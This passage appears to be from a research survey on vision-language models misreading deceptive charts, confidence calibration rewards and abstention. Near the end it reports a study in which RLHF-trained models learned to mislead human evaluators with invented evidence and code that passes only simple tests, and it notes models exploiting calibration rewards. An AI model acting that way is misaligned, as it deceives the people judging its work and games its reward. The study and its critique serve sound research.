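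The ranking is weak evidence, though. CALVI has only 45 misleading items, so a score of 24% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.24 \times 0.76}{45}} \approx 0.064$$

or about six points. If all 19 models were equally good, luck alone would lift the best of them to around 36%. The top two places on such a test could easily go to weak models.

The results are somewhat different on the full set of 143 charts. The rank correlation between the models' ChartQA scores and their scores on misleading charts is about 0.4, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Chance would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about 9% of the time. The four best models on misleading charts were also among the five best on ChartQA, although much of their lead came from the real-life charts, where memory helps.

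Weak models sometimes beat better ones, possibly because they can't read a chart well enough to be misled by it. A model that can hardly read a chart guesses, and gets about a third of multiple-choice questions right. A slightly better model sees that one bar is much taller, ignores the axis and picks the wrong answer the chart suggests. Only a model that reads both the bars and the axis avoids this mistake. If so, the first improvements in chart reading could make a model easier to fool. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would explain how InternVL2.5-2B could do well on ordinary charts and worse than chance on misleading ones.

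Results from ChartMoE, a model built for charts, better support the researchers' argument. In *Navigating the Mirage*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it on 122 ordinary charts and 122 misleading ones. It correctly answered 88.5% of the questions about the ordinary charts and 32.0% of those about the misleading ones. The two sets contain different questions, so the misleading set may be harder for other reasons, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 56-point gap.

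### Trap answers and other errors

Accuracy does not show whether a misleader caused an error. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Unmasking Deceptive Visuals* with Misleading ChartQA, a set of 3,026 multiple-choice questions covering 21 misleaders and ten chart types. Each question has one correct answer, one trap answer and two other wrong answers. Visualization experts prepared 155 questions, some from earlier tests, and GPT-4o produced variations by changing the charts' data and appearance. Twenty doctoral students then checked the results and rejected 29%.

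The table shows how often some of the 24 models chose each kind of answer, in percent.

| Model | Correct | Trap answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.9 | 43.2 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.9 | 19.0 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 37.7 | 34.9 | 27.4 |
| InternVL3, 8 billion | 42.0 | 31.5 | 26.5 |
| InternVL3, 78 billion | 50.0 | 33.1 | 16.9 |

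Averaged over all 24 models, 37.6% of answers were correct and 35.0% were trap answers. The trap answer accounted for 56% of errors. If the models had chosen among the wrong answers at random, it would have accounted for a third.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are similarly accurate but make very different errors. GPT-4.1 picked the trap answer twice as often as the two other wrong answers combined. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it slightly less often than expected by chance, so most of its errors look like ordinary misreadings. A developer would need different remedies for the two models, but a reward that treats all wrong answers alike does not distinguish between their errors.

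Larger models made fewer errors, but they did not always give fewer trap answers. Between the 8-billion and 78-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3, trap answers rose slightly while other wrong answers fell by almost ten points. In the earlier InternVL2.5 family, trap answers fell from 39.7% in the smallest version to 32.0% in the largest. When Chen and colleagues asked all the models to think step by step, average accuracy barely changed, going from 37.6% to 37.1%.

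The models' errors also varied by chart type. On line charts, the models chose the trap answer 37% of the time and another wrong answer 23% of the time. On stacked area charts, they chose the trap answer only 14% of the time but another wrong answer 58% of the time. A model can be misled by a false pattern only if it reads the chart well enough to see it, so a low rate of trap answers is a good sign only if accuracy is also high.

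Among the misleaders, axes that run in an unusual direction had the highest trap rate, 63%, and models answered only 25% of those questions correctly. Cherry-picked data came next at 51%, and improperly aggregated data had the lowest rate, 9%.

Misleading ChartQA has no honest version of each chart for comparison, so its trap rates don't isolate the effect of the misleading design. Models may choose some trap answers for unrelated reasons, for example because the other wrong answers are implausible.

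### Scores in 2026

Zhang and colleagues, who share several members with Chen's team, ran newer models on 305 of these questions. They also used 110 deceptive charts from earlier studies of human readers. Their paper is mainly about a system for resisting deception, but it includes scores for models without that system:

| Model | Correct, 305 questions | Trap answer, 305 questions | Correct, 110 charts | Trap answer, 110 charts |
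|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 45.6 | 40.0 | 35.5 | 31.8 |
| o4-mini | 55.1 | 34.4 | 69.1 | 17.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.2 | 21.0 | 62.7 | 17.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.5 | 19.3 | 68.2 | 14.5 |

Much of the rise in the best score, from 50% in 2025 to 70.5% in 2026, must come from differences in the selection of questions, the prompts or the settings, because nominally the same models also scored higher in the second paper. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 37.9% to 67.2%, and o4-mini from 37.4% to 55.1%. Even within the 2026 paper, the untreated Qwen3-VL has a trap rate of 40.0% in the main comparison and 27.2% in a later one.

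Comparisons within the table are safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only ten more of the 305 questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and lighter model, and on the 110 charts it did no better than o4-mini. About two thirds of Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors on the 305 questions were trap answers, twice the share that random errors would produce. Newer models have come out since and may score higher.

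Tonglet and colleagues provide a more consistent comparison over time, because they later ran a few models from 2025 on their original questions. GPT-5 scored 55.9% on misleading charts and 89.5% on ordinary charts, which were 16 and 18 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores. The gap between the two kinds of chart was therefore 32 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 34 for GPT-5. On ChartQA, GPT-5 scored slightly lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (89.6% against 90.8%), so the improvement on misleading charts did not show up there.

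General progress has made models more accurate on misleading charts, but it is harder to say whether it has made them less sensitive to the deception. A model that reads every chart better will also get more misleading ones right, even if a deceptive axis lowers its accuracy as much as before. Separating general improvement from reduced sensitivity to deception requires testing models on honest and deceptive charts of the same data.

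### The same data drawn honestly and deceptively

A team led from York University in Canada has done two studies of this kind. In the first, *The Perils of Chart Deception*, Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025) plotted 800 real datasets twice, once honestly and once deceptively, with 100 pairs for each of eight designs. Ten models used a seven-point scale to answer a question about each chart, such as how strongly a trend rises or falls. The prompts gave no hint that a chart might be misleading.

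The researchers counted a model as misled by a design if its answers differed significantly between the two versions. Inverted axes misled all ten models, stretched or squashed charts misled nine, and truncated axes misled seven. Gemini 2.5 Pro and two small open models, InternLM and MiniCPM, did best by this measure, each misled by only three designs.

A shift in answers is an imperfect measure of deception. A model can misread the honest chart and happen to get closer to the truth on the deceptive one. It can also appear robust because it ignores the chart. For truncated axes, two of the models that passed, LLaVA and InternLM, have a test statistic of exactly −1.00, which is what the test gives when only one of the 100 pairs of answers differs. They probably gave almost the same answer whatever the chart looked like.

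The second study, Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*, corrects for ordinary errors. The researchers calculated the right answer $G_i$ for each pair from the data. If $O_i$ is the model's answer to the original chart and $M_i$ its answer to the misleading one, then over $N$ pairs

$$\text{Deception Score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(|M_i - G_i| - |O_i - G_i|\Big)$$

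Suppose the right answer is option 3, and a model chooses option 4 for the honest chart and option 6 for the deceptive one. Its error grows from one step to three, so this pair contributes 2. A score of zero means the deceptive design added no error on average. The table gives the scores for all eight designs together and for two of them separately.

| Model | All designs | Inverted axis | Truncated axis |
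|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.42 | 2.19 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 1.97 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion parameters | 0.25 | 2.57 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 0.64 | 2.09 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 0.62 | 2.11 | 0.15 |

Inverted axes cause the largest errors in these results. Reading a moderate increase as a moderate decrease adds four steps of error, so a model that reversed the trend on about half the charts would score about 2. Inverted axes account for nearly half of GPT-4o's total error. The two Gemini models mostly avoided the reversal, so the problem is not inherent to models of this type.

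Larger Qwen3-VL models did not do better. The smallest has the lowest overall Deception Score, but this is not evidence of careful reading, because on truncated axes its answers to the honest and deceptive charts apparently did not differ. The score corrects for errors on the honest chart, but a model that ignores the chart still scores zero, so the score is best read alongside plain accuracy.

The two studies' results differ in places. Truncated axes significantly shifted Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers in 2025 but not in 2026, and stretched charts affected nearly every model in the first study but had little effect in the second. The second study used different charts and mostly different models. The result for inverted axes held in both studies and is consistent with Chen and colleagues' trap rates. Results for the other designs depend more on the test.

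### Where people and models differ

Tonglet and colleagues found that their models did much worse than the people tested in CHARTOM on charts that use areas (7.4% correct, against 91.5%) but better on charts with dual axes (35.5%, against 16.1%).

The 84-point difference between people and models in judging areas is based on only five charts. Nineteen models gave 95 answers, seven of them correct, and 13 models got none right. A few unusually hard questions could produce this result. Larger tests do not show that areas are a special weakness. Bubbles with exaggerated sizes had a moderate effect in Mahbub and colleagues' second study, and in Misleading ChartQA the models chose the trap answer only 19% of the time when visual sizes did not match the data. Models may well be worse than people at judging areas, but the true difference is probably much smaller.

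Models scored 35.5% on dual-axis charts, which does not show that they read them well. The result comes from eight charts, and the score is close to the expected score from guessing on a typical multiple-choice question in the set. People scored far below that, presumably because they believed what the two lines seemed to show.

In other respects, models and people make similar errors. In earlier experiments, people who knew about truncated axes still overestimated the differences. Models can also misread a chart after identifying its flaw or being told about it. Tonglet and colleagues found no significant benefit from telling a model exactly which flaw a chart had. Mahbub and colleagues describe cases in which Gemini 2.5 Flash recorded that an axis was inverted but still answered according to the slope of the line. Chen and colleagues observed models identifying a misleading category order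 without correcting it.

These differences matter to someone who checks a model's answer against the chart. If a model misjudges two circles that a person can easily compare, the person will probably catch the mistake. But if the chart fools both in the same way, the person's own impression will seem to confirm the model's wrong answer.

### Recognizing what is wrong

*When Visuals Aren't the Problem* (Lalai, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could recognize misleading charts and captions, rather than answer questions about the data. It used about 3,000 chart-caption pairs, mostly from Twitter and Reddit. Some pairs had a design flaw in the chart, some had a caption that drew a false conclusion from a sound chart, some had both problems, and some had neither. The models received descriptions of seven design flaws and seven reasoning errors and had to list those that applied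 to each pair.

Models were better at identifying flaws in a chart's design than errors in its caption. Their F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1, combine the share of errors a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.69 when only the chart was flawed and 0.50 when only the caption was. GPT-5 scored 0.67 and 0.53, and the other six models showed the same pattern. This limitation is serious in practice because people who misled others with COVID-19 charts on Twitter mostly did so by drawing false conclusions.

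Average scores don't show how much performance varied by type of error. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.89 for dual axes, which are easy to see, and 0.71 for captions that claimed a cause without evidence, which often contain telltale words. It scored 0.49 for inverted axes, while GPT-5 scored only 0.15. Scores were lowest for captions that simply misread the chart, with no model above 0.10. To find such an error, a model has to read the chart's values and compare them with the caption.

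The models also raised many false alarms. Lalai and colleagues included 611 pairs with no errors, and Gemini 3 Pro correctly reported none in 46.6% of them. GPT-5 managed 29.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 3.9%. Suppose one chart in ten on a website is misleading. Even if Gemini 3 Pro caught every one of those, it would also flag 53% of the honest charts, and the share of flagged charts that were really misleading would be

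$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.534} \approx 17\%$$

The prompt probably contributed to this by listing 14 possible errors, which encourages a model to find at least one. Most people who ask about a chart give no such list, so the false-alarm rates do not predict how often a model would report errors in an honest chart unprompted. But they show that a high detection rate means little unless the model is also tested on honest charts.

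Another benchmark, Misviz, focuses on design flaws. Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues (2026, *Automating the detection of misleading visualizations*) collected 2,604 real charts, labelled them with 12 types of flaw and generated a much larger synthetic set for training. They tested recent models, rule-based checkers and classifiers that use the charts' axes, and concluded that detecting misleading charts is still very difficult.

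### A test of answer rewards

None of these studies shows how rewarding correct answers changes a model's response to misleading charts, because they compare finished models that differ in size, data and training method. Lalai and colleagues come closest to a before-and-after comparison. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a version that another developer had fine-tuned on ChartQA. The fine-tuned version was slightly worse at naming errors (0.24 against 0.27) and passed fewer of the error-free pairs (61.7% against 73.0%). This suggests that practice on ordinary chart questions does not teach a model to notice misleading ones. But the comparison covers only one model, the task was to name flaws rather than answer questions, and fine-tuning on examples can have different effects from reinforcement learning.

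Zhang and colleagues used GRPO, but they trained on misleading charts and penalised trap answers more heavily than other errors. Their results cannot show what happens when most charts are not misleading and all wrong answers receive the same reward.

A direct test would start with several copies of one model. Researchers would train one copy with an answer reward on ordinary chart questions, train another to imitate solutions to the same questions, and leave a third untrained. They would then give all three the same data in honest and deceptive charts and count how often each chose the trap answer. If $D$ is the trap rate on deceptive charts and $H$ the rate at which the model picks the same wrong answer on honest ones, the effect of training on deception is

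$$(D_{\text{after}} - H_{\text{after}}) - (D_{\text{before}} - H_{\text{before}})$$

For example, suppose training lowers $D$ from 35% to 30% and $H$ from 10% to 5%. The model makes fewer errors on both kinds of chart, but the deceptive design still adds 25 percentage points to the error rate, so the effect is zero. A negative effect would mean training made the model harder to fool, and a positive effect would mean it made the model easier to fool.

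The test would need to be fairly large. If two versions of a model differ on 20% of the questions, the standard error of the difference between their trap rates on 305 questions is about 2.6 points, so a real change of three or four points could go unnoticed. With the 800 pairs from Mahbub and colleagues, it would be about 1.6 points. The researchers would also need to repeat the training with several random seeds, because Zhao and colleagues found that results can vary more between seeds than between training sets. Training another copy on questions that include some inverted and truncated axes would show whether a more varied training set stops the model from using height or slope as a shortcut.

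Chen and colleagues have already tested both sizes of Qwen2.5-VL that the three chart-training studies started from, and found trap rates of 30.6% for the smaller and 34.9% for the larger. Running the trained versions on the same questions would be an easy first step, but only paired charts could show whether a change in the trap rate came from the models resisting the misleading design or reading charts better in general.

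## Whether models know when they may have misread

A misread value does less damage if the model warns that it is unsure, because the reader then has a reason to check the chart. The warning is useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. The answer reward does not depend on the model's confidence, and it favors guessing over admitting doubt.

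### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model can't read the height of an unlabelled bar but has a 20% chance of guessing it to within 5%. If an answer that close earns 1 and any other response earns 0, a guess earns 0.2 on average and "I can't tell" earns 0. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this kind of scoring encourages overconfident guessing.

GRPO then makes abstaining rarer. If some attempts at a question guess correctly, the wrong guesses and the abstentions all receive the same negative advantage, so training discourages both equally. Abstentions avoid this penalty only when no attempt at the question succeeds.

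The same reward would favour abstaining if the stored answer were "cannot be inferred". A model gets no practice at abstaining if every question in its training set has a definite value as its answer.

### Confidence after training

The clearest evidence that RLVR makes models overconfident comes from mathematics problems in text. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested it on a 2024 mathematics competition. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001 (a standard deviation of about 0.03). The model ended up almost equally certain of its right and wrong answers.

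To measure overconfidence, Ma and colleagues sorted the answers into groups by confidence and kept the groups in which average confidence $c_m$ exceeded accuracy $a_m$. If group $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $N$ answers, the positive calibration error is

$$\text{PCE} = \sum_{m:\,c_m > a_m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,(c_m - a_m)$$

Overconfidence rose from 0.312 before training to 0.362 after, so most of it was already there. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) likewise found severe overconfidence both in models trained with RLVR and in ordinary instruction-tuned ones.

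Ma and colleagues attribute the rise to the reward itself, which is highest when a model puts all its probability on correct responses. They argue that the model will settle on a single response and remain just as certain on unfamiliar questions, where that response may be wrong. They prove that settling on one correct response is optimal. But spreading the probability over several correct responses gets the same reward, so the reward allows the model to settle on one but doesn't require it. Zhao and colleagues did find that entropy, which measures how spread out a model's predictions are, fell when they trained on images.

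Damani and colleagues compared ordinary RLVR with RLCR, a method that also rewards calibration. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on HotpotQA, a set of text questions, after removing some of the passages needed to answer them. Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
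|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLVR seems to have improved calibration on HotpotQA only because the model was right more often. A model that reported full confidence in every answer and was right 63% of the time would have a calibration error of 0.37. The RLVR model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, calibration got worse. Training could likewise make a chart model look better calibrated on familiar charts without making it any better at recognizing its mistakes.

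### A reward for stating the right confidence

RLCR asks the model to write a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1 with its answer. If $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = a - (c-a)^2$$

A wrong answer receives a penalty of 0.81 at a confidence of 0.9, but only 0.25 at 0.5. A correct answer receives a reward of 0.99 at 0.9 and 0.75 at 0.5. Raising confidence from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore adds 0.24 to the reward for a correct answer but 0.56 to the penalty for a wrong one.

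If the model's true chance of being right is $p$, its expected reward is

$$p\,[1-(1-c)^2] - (1-p)\,c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when $c = p$, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right. A model with a 60% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.36 if it states 0.6, 0.27 if it states 0.9 and 0.20 if it claims certainty. The $p^2$ term grows with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

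Besides its gains on HotpotQA, RLCR cut the calibration error on mathematics from 0.26 under RLVR to 0.10. Ma and colleagues had less success with RLCR. Its accuracy on mathematics was 4.3 points lower than that of their own method, which scores the reasoning and the stated confidence separately and matched GRPO's accuracy. They show that when a model is overconfident, the changes that raise its accuracy conflict with those that improve its calibration. This is consistent with the formula, which identifies the best possible behaviour but doesn't establish whether training will reach it.

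The size of the penalty also matters. If the squared term has weight $k$, a model that states its true chance of being right earns $p - kp(1-p)$ on average. With $k = 2$ and $p = 0.3$, that is −0.12. The model could earn 0 instead by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, prove that the reward prevents this strategy only if $k$ is at most 1. They also observed models exploiting rewards that allow it on some questions in real datasets.

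Another difficulty is that models use very few confidence values. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that right and wrong answers often had the same few values, even after calibration training. They instead calculate confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to two reserved tokens, which can take any value between 0 and 1.

For charts, a calibration reward would teach a model to predict whether its answer will match the answer key, not whether it has read the chart faithfully. A model that halves every value could correctly be very confident about a ratio, because halving both values leaves the ratio unchanged. If the answer key contained trap answers, the model would learn to give them with high confidence.

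### Confidence in seeing and in reasoning

A single confidence score does not show whether a model is unsure of what it sees or of its calculation. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, have the model state the two separately. They combine the visual confidence $v$ and the reasoning confidence $s$ with a harmonic mean:

$$\frac{2vs}{v+s}$$

If a model's confidence is 0.9 for its arithmetic but only 0.2 for a bar's height, the combined score is 0.33, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.55. The reward compares the combined score with whether the answer is correct, as in RLCR.

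Visual confidence needs its own training target, but the training data do not record whether the model saw the image correctly. Xiao and colleagues estimate this from how much the model's predictions change when random patches covering 80% of the image are hidden, and from how certain the model is of each word in its description. Both signals could be high even when a misleading chart has given the model a false impression. A model that compares the heights of bars on a truncated axis is using the image and may be certain of what it sees, so it would get a high visual score.

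They trained Qwen3-VL models on 12,000 visual reasoning problems and tested them on 13 benchmarks. The table gives the averages for the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 0.421 |
| RLCR | 70.4% | 0.167 |
| VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.098 |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, the error fell from 0.401 to 0.071. VL-Calibration weights the penalty on the combined score by 2, which would be unsafe under Tan and colleagues' analysis. Accuracy still rose, so deliberate wrong answers were probably uncommon.

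None of the 13 benchmarks consists only of charts. The closest is a set of 1,800 problems that mixes charts with diagrams, tables and other images. The smaller model's calibration error on this set fell from 0.622 to 0.026, which is encouraging, but the model could still be poorly calibrated on the charts.

Xiao and colleagues also removed the images from a set of visual mathematics problems. The untrained model's average confidence was still 0.698, compared with 0.532 after RLCR and 0.218 after VL-Calibration, so the VL-Calibration model was much better at detecting that the image was missing. Detecting a misread image is harder, and misperceived images remained the main cause of that model's confident errors.

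The closest evidence on how the answer reward affects confidence in reading pictures comes from medical images. In *Separating Capability from Confidence*, Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained two vision-language models with GRPO and found that the models' stated confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right. Small classifiers that used the models' internal activity predicted correctness substantially better. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports a similar gap in an older model, Qwen2-VL-2B. On badly darkened images, the model was right 22% of the time but stated an average confidence of 0.87, even though its internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones well. A model may therefore have useful information about its own errors that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

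### Charts that do not settle the question

The home-sales chart covers only 2015 and 2016, so the question "How many homes were sold in 2017?" can't be answered from it. The question "Why did sales fall in 2016?" has a false premise. In both cases, a model should point out the problem.

In *ChartHal*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,062 questions about charts from scientific papers. Of these, 823 were unanswerable because they were irrelevant to the chart, asked for missing information or contradicted the data. Models wrote free-form answers, and GPT-4o judged whether each one invented anything. The table shows the percentage of answers that passed.

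| Model | Answerable | Irrelevant | Missing information | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.6 | 36.8 | 52.6 | 49.5 |
| GPT-5 | 67.8 | 23.1 | 30.8 | 16.7 |
| o4-mini | 67.4 | 11.5 | 12.2 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 50.6 | 65.1 | 69.8 | 19.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 47.3 | 25.7 | 25.3 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 36.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

GPT-5 and o4-mini did equally well on answerable questions, but GPT-5 was much better at spotting false premises. More reasoning effort barely helped. Wang and colleagues suspect that training favours producing an answer over checking whether one exists. That is plausible, but the three chart-training studies started from the two smallest models in the table, and these accepted nearly every false premise before that training. Reinforcement learning on chart answers therefore cannot have caused the failure,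 though it could make it worse or leave it uncorrected.

ChartQAPro also includes human-written unanswerable questions designed to stay close to each chart's topic. Masry and colleagues report that Gemini 2.0 Flash handled 63% of them correctly, GPT-4o 50% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48%. Three models built specifically for charts scored between 0% and 0.3%. Those models were trained on example answers rather than rewards, and they were also weak on ordinary questions. Still, their near-zero scores suggest that chart training without unanswerable questions can leave a model with almost no tendency to abstain.

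A high score on unanswerable questions can also mislead, because a model that always abstains would get 100%. InternVL2.5-8B scored 54% on ChartQAPro's unanswerable questions but only 31% on the rest. A general image benchmark that *Dr. No* (2026) describes addresses this by pairing each answerable question with an unanswerable version and giving credit only if the model handles both. For the home-sales chart, the pair could ask for sales in 2016 and in 2017.

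*From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) points out that a test with an "unanswerable" option measures whether a model can recognize an unanswerable question when prompted, not whether it would mention the problem unasked. Some tests also contain cues that reveal the answer. One makes table questions unanswerable by blanking out cells, and a classifier that saw only the image could identify those questions with over 99% accuracy.

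### What rewarding abstention does to accuracy

One way to make abstaining worthwhile is to give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. Tan and colleagues describe a version in which a wrong answer earns

$$-\frac{t}{1-t}$$

where $t$ is the confidence above which the model should answer. If $t$ is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would then lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should abstain. One with a 90% chance would gain 0.6 points.

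Abstaining inevitably loses some correct answers, because a model that abstains at 60% confidence gives up answers that would have been right more often than not. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) shows this trade-off on text questions. Training on answers alone gave the highest scores for matching the answer key, but 24.8% of responses to answerable questions lacked support in the evidence. Training the model to abstain when evidence was insufficient cut that share to 8.3% but lowered the answer-key scores somewhat.

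Results on images suggest that rewarding the final answer does not always make models less willing to abstain. *HumblePRM* (2026) tested this with safety questions about ambiguous images. The untrained model abstained because of the ambiguity in 48.7% of cases, and a model rewarded for its final decision did so in 48.3%. Rewarding individual reasoning steps raised the figure to 61.6%. On clear images, both rewards raised accuracy by the same amount. Neither study used charts, which are harder to judge than blurry photographs because a chart can look clear and still lack the necessary data.

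### Is confident misreading shown for charts?

Existing studies show that models misread charts and often answer questions the chart doesn't contain enough information to answer, but not that rewarding correct chart answers makes models more confident in their misreadings. That effect is inferred from text mathematics, where training raised confidence, and from medical images, where trained models' confidence was a poor indicator of accuracy. Even general evidence on confidence in chart reading is limited. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) provides the closest evidence, using HallusionBench, a yes-or-no test that includes charts among other images. For most of the models tested, 25–30% of the answers that depended least on the image were wrong but more confident than the model's median answer.

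The inference is reasonable, because the answer reward scores confident and hesitant errors the same on any subject. But the size of the effect on charts is unknown, and the result from *HumblePRM* is a reason not to assume it is large. Researchers could measure it by comparing the existing chart models' stated confidence before and after training, on honest and deceptive versions of the same charts.

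## When a model's misreading convinces a person

A wrong chart reading does little harm if the reader rejects it. The best-known experiment on this found that training models to win people's approval made their wrong outputs more convincing. The effect was much smaller when the same researchers rewarded only correct outputs, which is evidence against the idea that rewarding correct answers teaches persuasion by itself. Neither version used charts, and critics have found serious flaws in the experiment's design.

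### From a wrong reading to a false belief

For training to teach a model to mislead, the model must read the chart wrongly and state the reading persuasively, the reader must fail to catch the error, and training must make this combination more frequent. Let $e$ be the share of answers that are wrong and $f$ the share of wrong answers that readers accept. The share of all answers that leave someone with a false belief is then $ef$, and training makes the model more misleading only if

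$$e_{\text{after}}\,f_{\text{after}} > e_{\text{before}}\,f_{\text{before}}$$

Persuasive wording raises $f$, and careful checking lowers it. Suppose training cuts a model's error rate from 40% to 20% but also makes its explanations smoother, so readers accept 60% of its wrong answers instead of 40%. Each wrong answer is now more likely to mislead someone, but the share of all answers that do so falls from 16% to 12%. The formula leaves out correct answers with false rationales, which can also misinform readers who study the rationales.

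### Training on human approval

The older method that relies on a reward model trained on people's preferences is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what this does to the people who judge the outputs. (They are a different team from the one that analysed when RLVR favours correct reasoning.)

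In their question-answering task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. One version learned from a general reward model built from users' votes on chatbot responses, and another from a task-specific one that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments.

In the programming task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote Python programs. A pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. To count as correct, it had to pass all the tests for that problem, an average of 34.

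The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and ten students with Python experience. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more money for correct judgements. For 250 questions per task, the evaluators judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which version had produced them.

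| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, percentage points | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The last row covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so a change in accuracy cannot explain the rise.

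The evaluators used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards, so carelessness alone does not explain their mistakes. The trained model invented more believable evidence and argued consistently for wrong answers, whereas the earlier version sometimes contradicted itself. One of the trained model's wrong programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

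### What the critics found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the question-answering model rarely had the information it needed to answer correctly, because the software cut each passage to a few hundred tokens when the average passage had about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

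They then trained a newer model with the general type of reward, had it reason step by step, and gave both it and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but again shortened its passages and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance.

They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the other two versions, so we don't know how persuasive their model's remaining errors are. But its higher accuracy alone could reduce the number of misleading answers. In the original experiment with the general reward, accuracy was about 52% before training and 50% after. If the acceptance rates in the table apply to all wrong answers, the share of answers that misled evaluators rose from about 22% to 35%. At 72% accuracy, that share would be about 20% even if evaluators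 still accepted 70% of the wrong answers.

A longer version of the critique, on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They said that popular training software often cuts off long inputs, and that they had withheld the passages from the reward model on purpose, because people with limited time cannot check long documents either. The critics object that the original paper never mentioned these choices and presented the setup as ordinary practice, but they accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

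The critics are right that the question-answering experiment does not show what well-run RLHF would do. It is better evidence of what happens when a judge rewards explanations it cannot check. A chart model would be in the same situation if its judge read the rationale without seeing the chart.

### When only correctness earns the reward

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues describe repeating the training with a reward for true correctness, which the model received only when its answer was right or its program passed every test. Evaluators judged outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions.

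Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. Acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than after training on approval. In question answering, the explanations were generally unconvincing and often left evaluators unsure. In programming, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence better predicted whether the program worked.

This is the closest available evidence on how an answer reward affects the people who read a model's output. It suggests that a model can make fewer errors without becoming much more persuasive, probably because the reward didn't depend on whether anyone found the argument convincing. By the formula above, the model may well have misled people less often overall.

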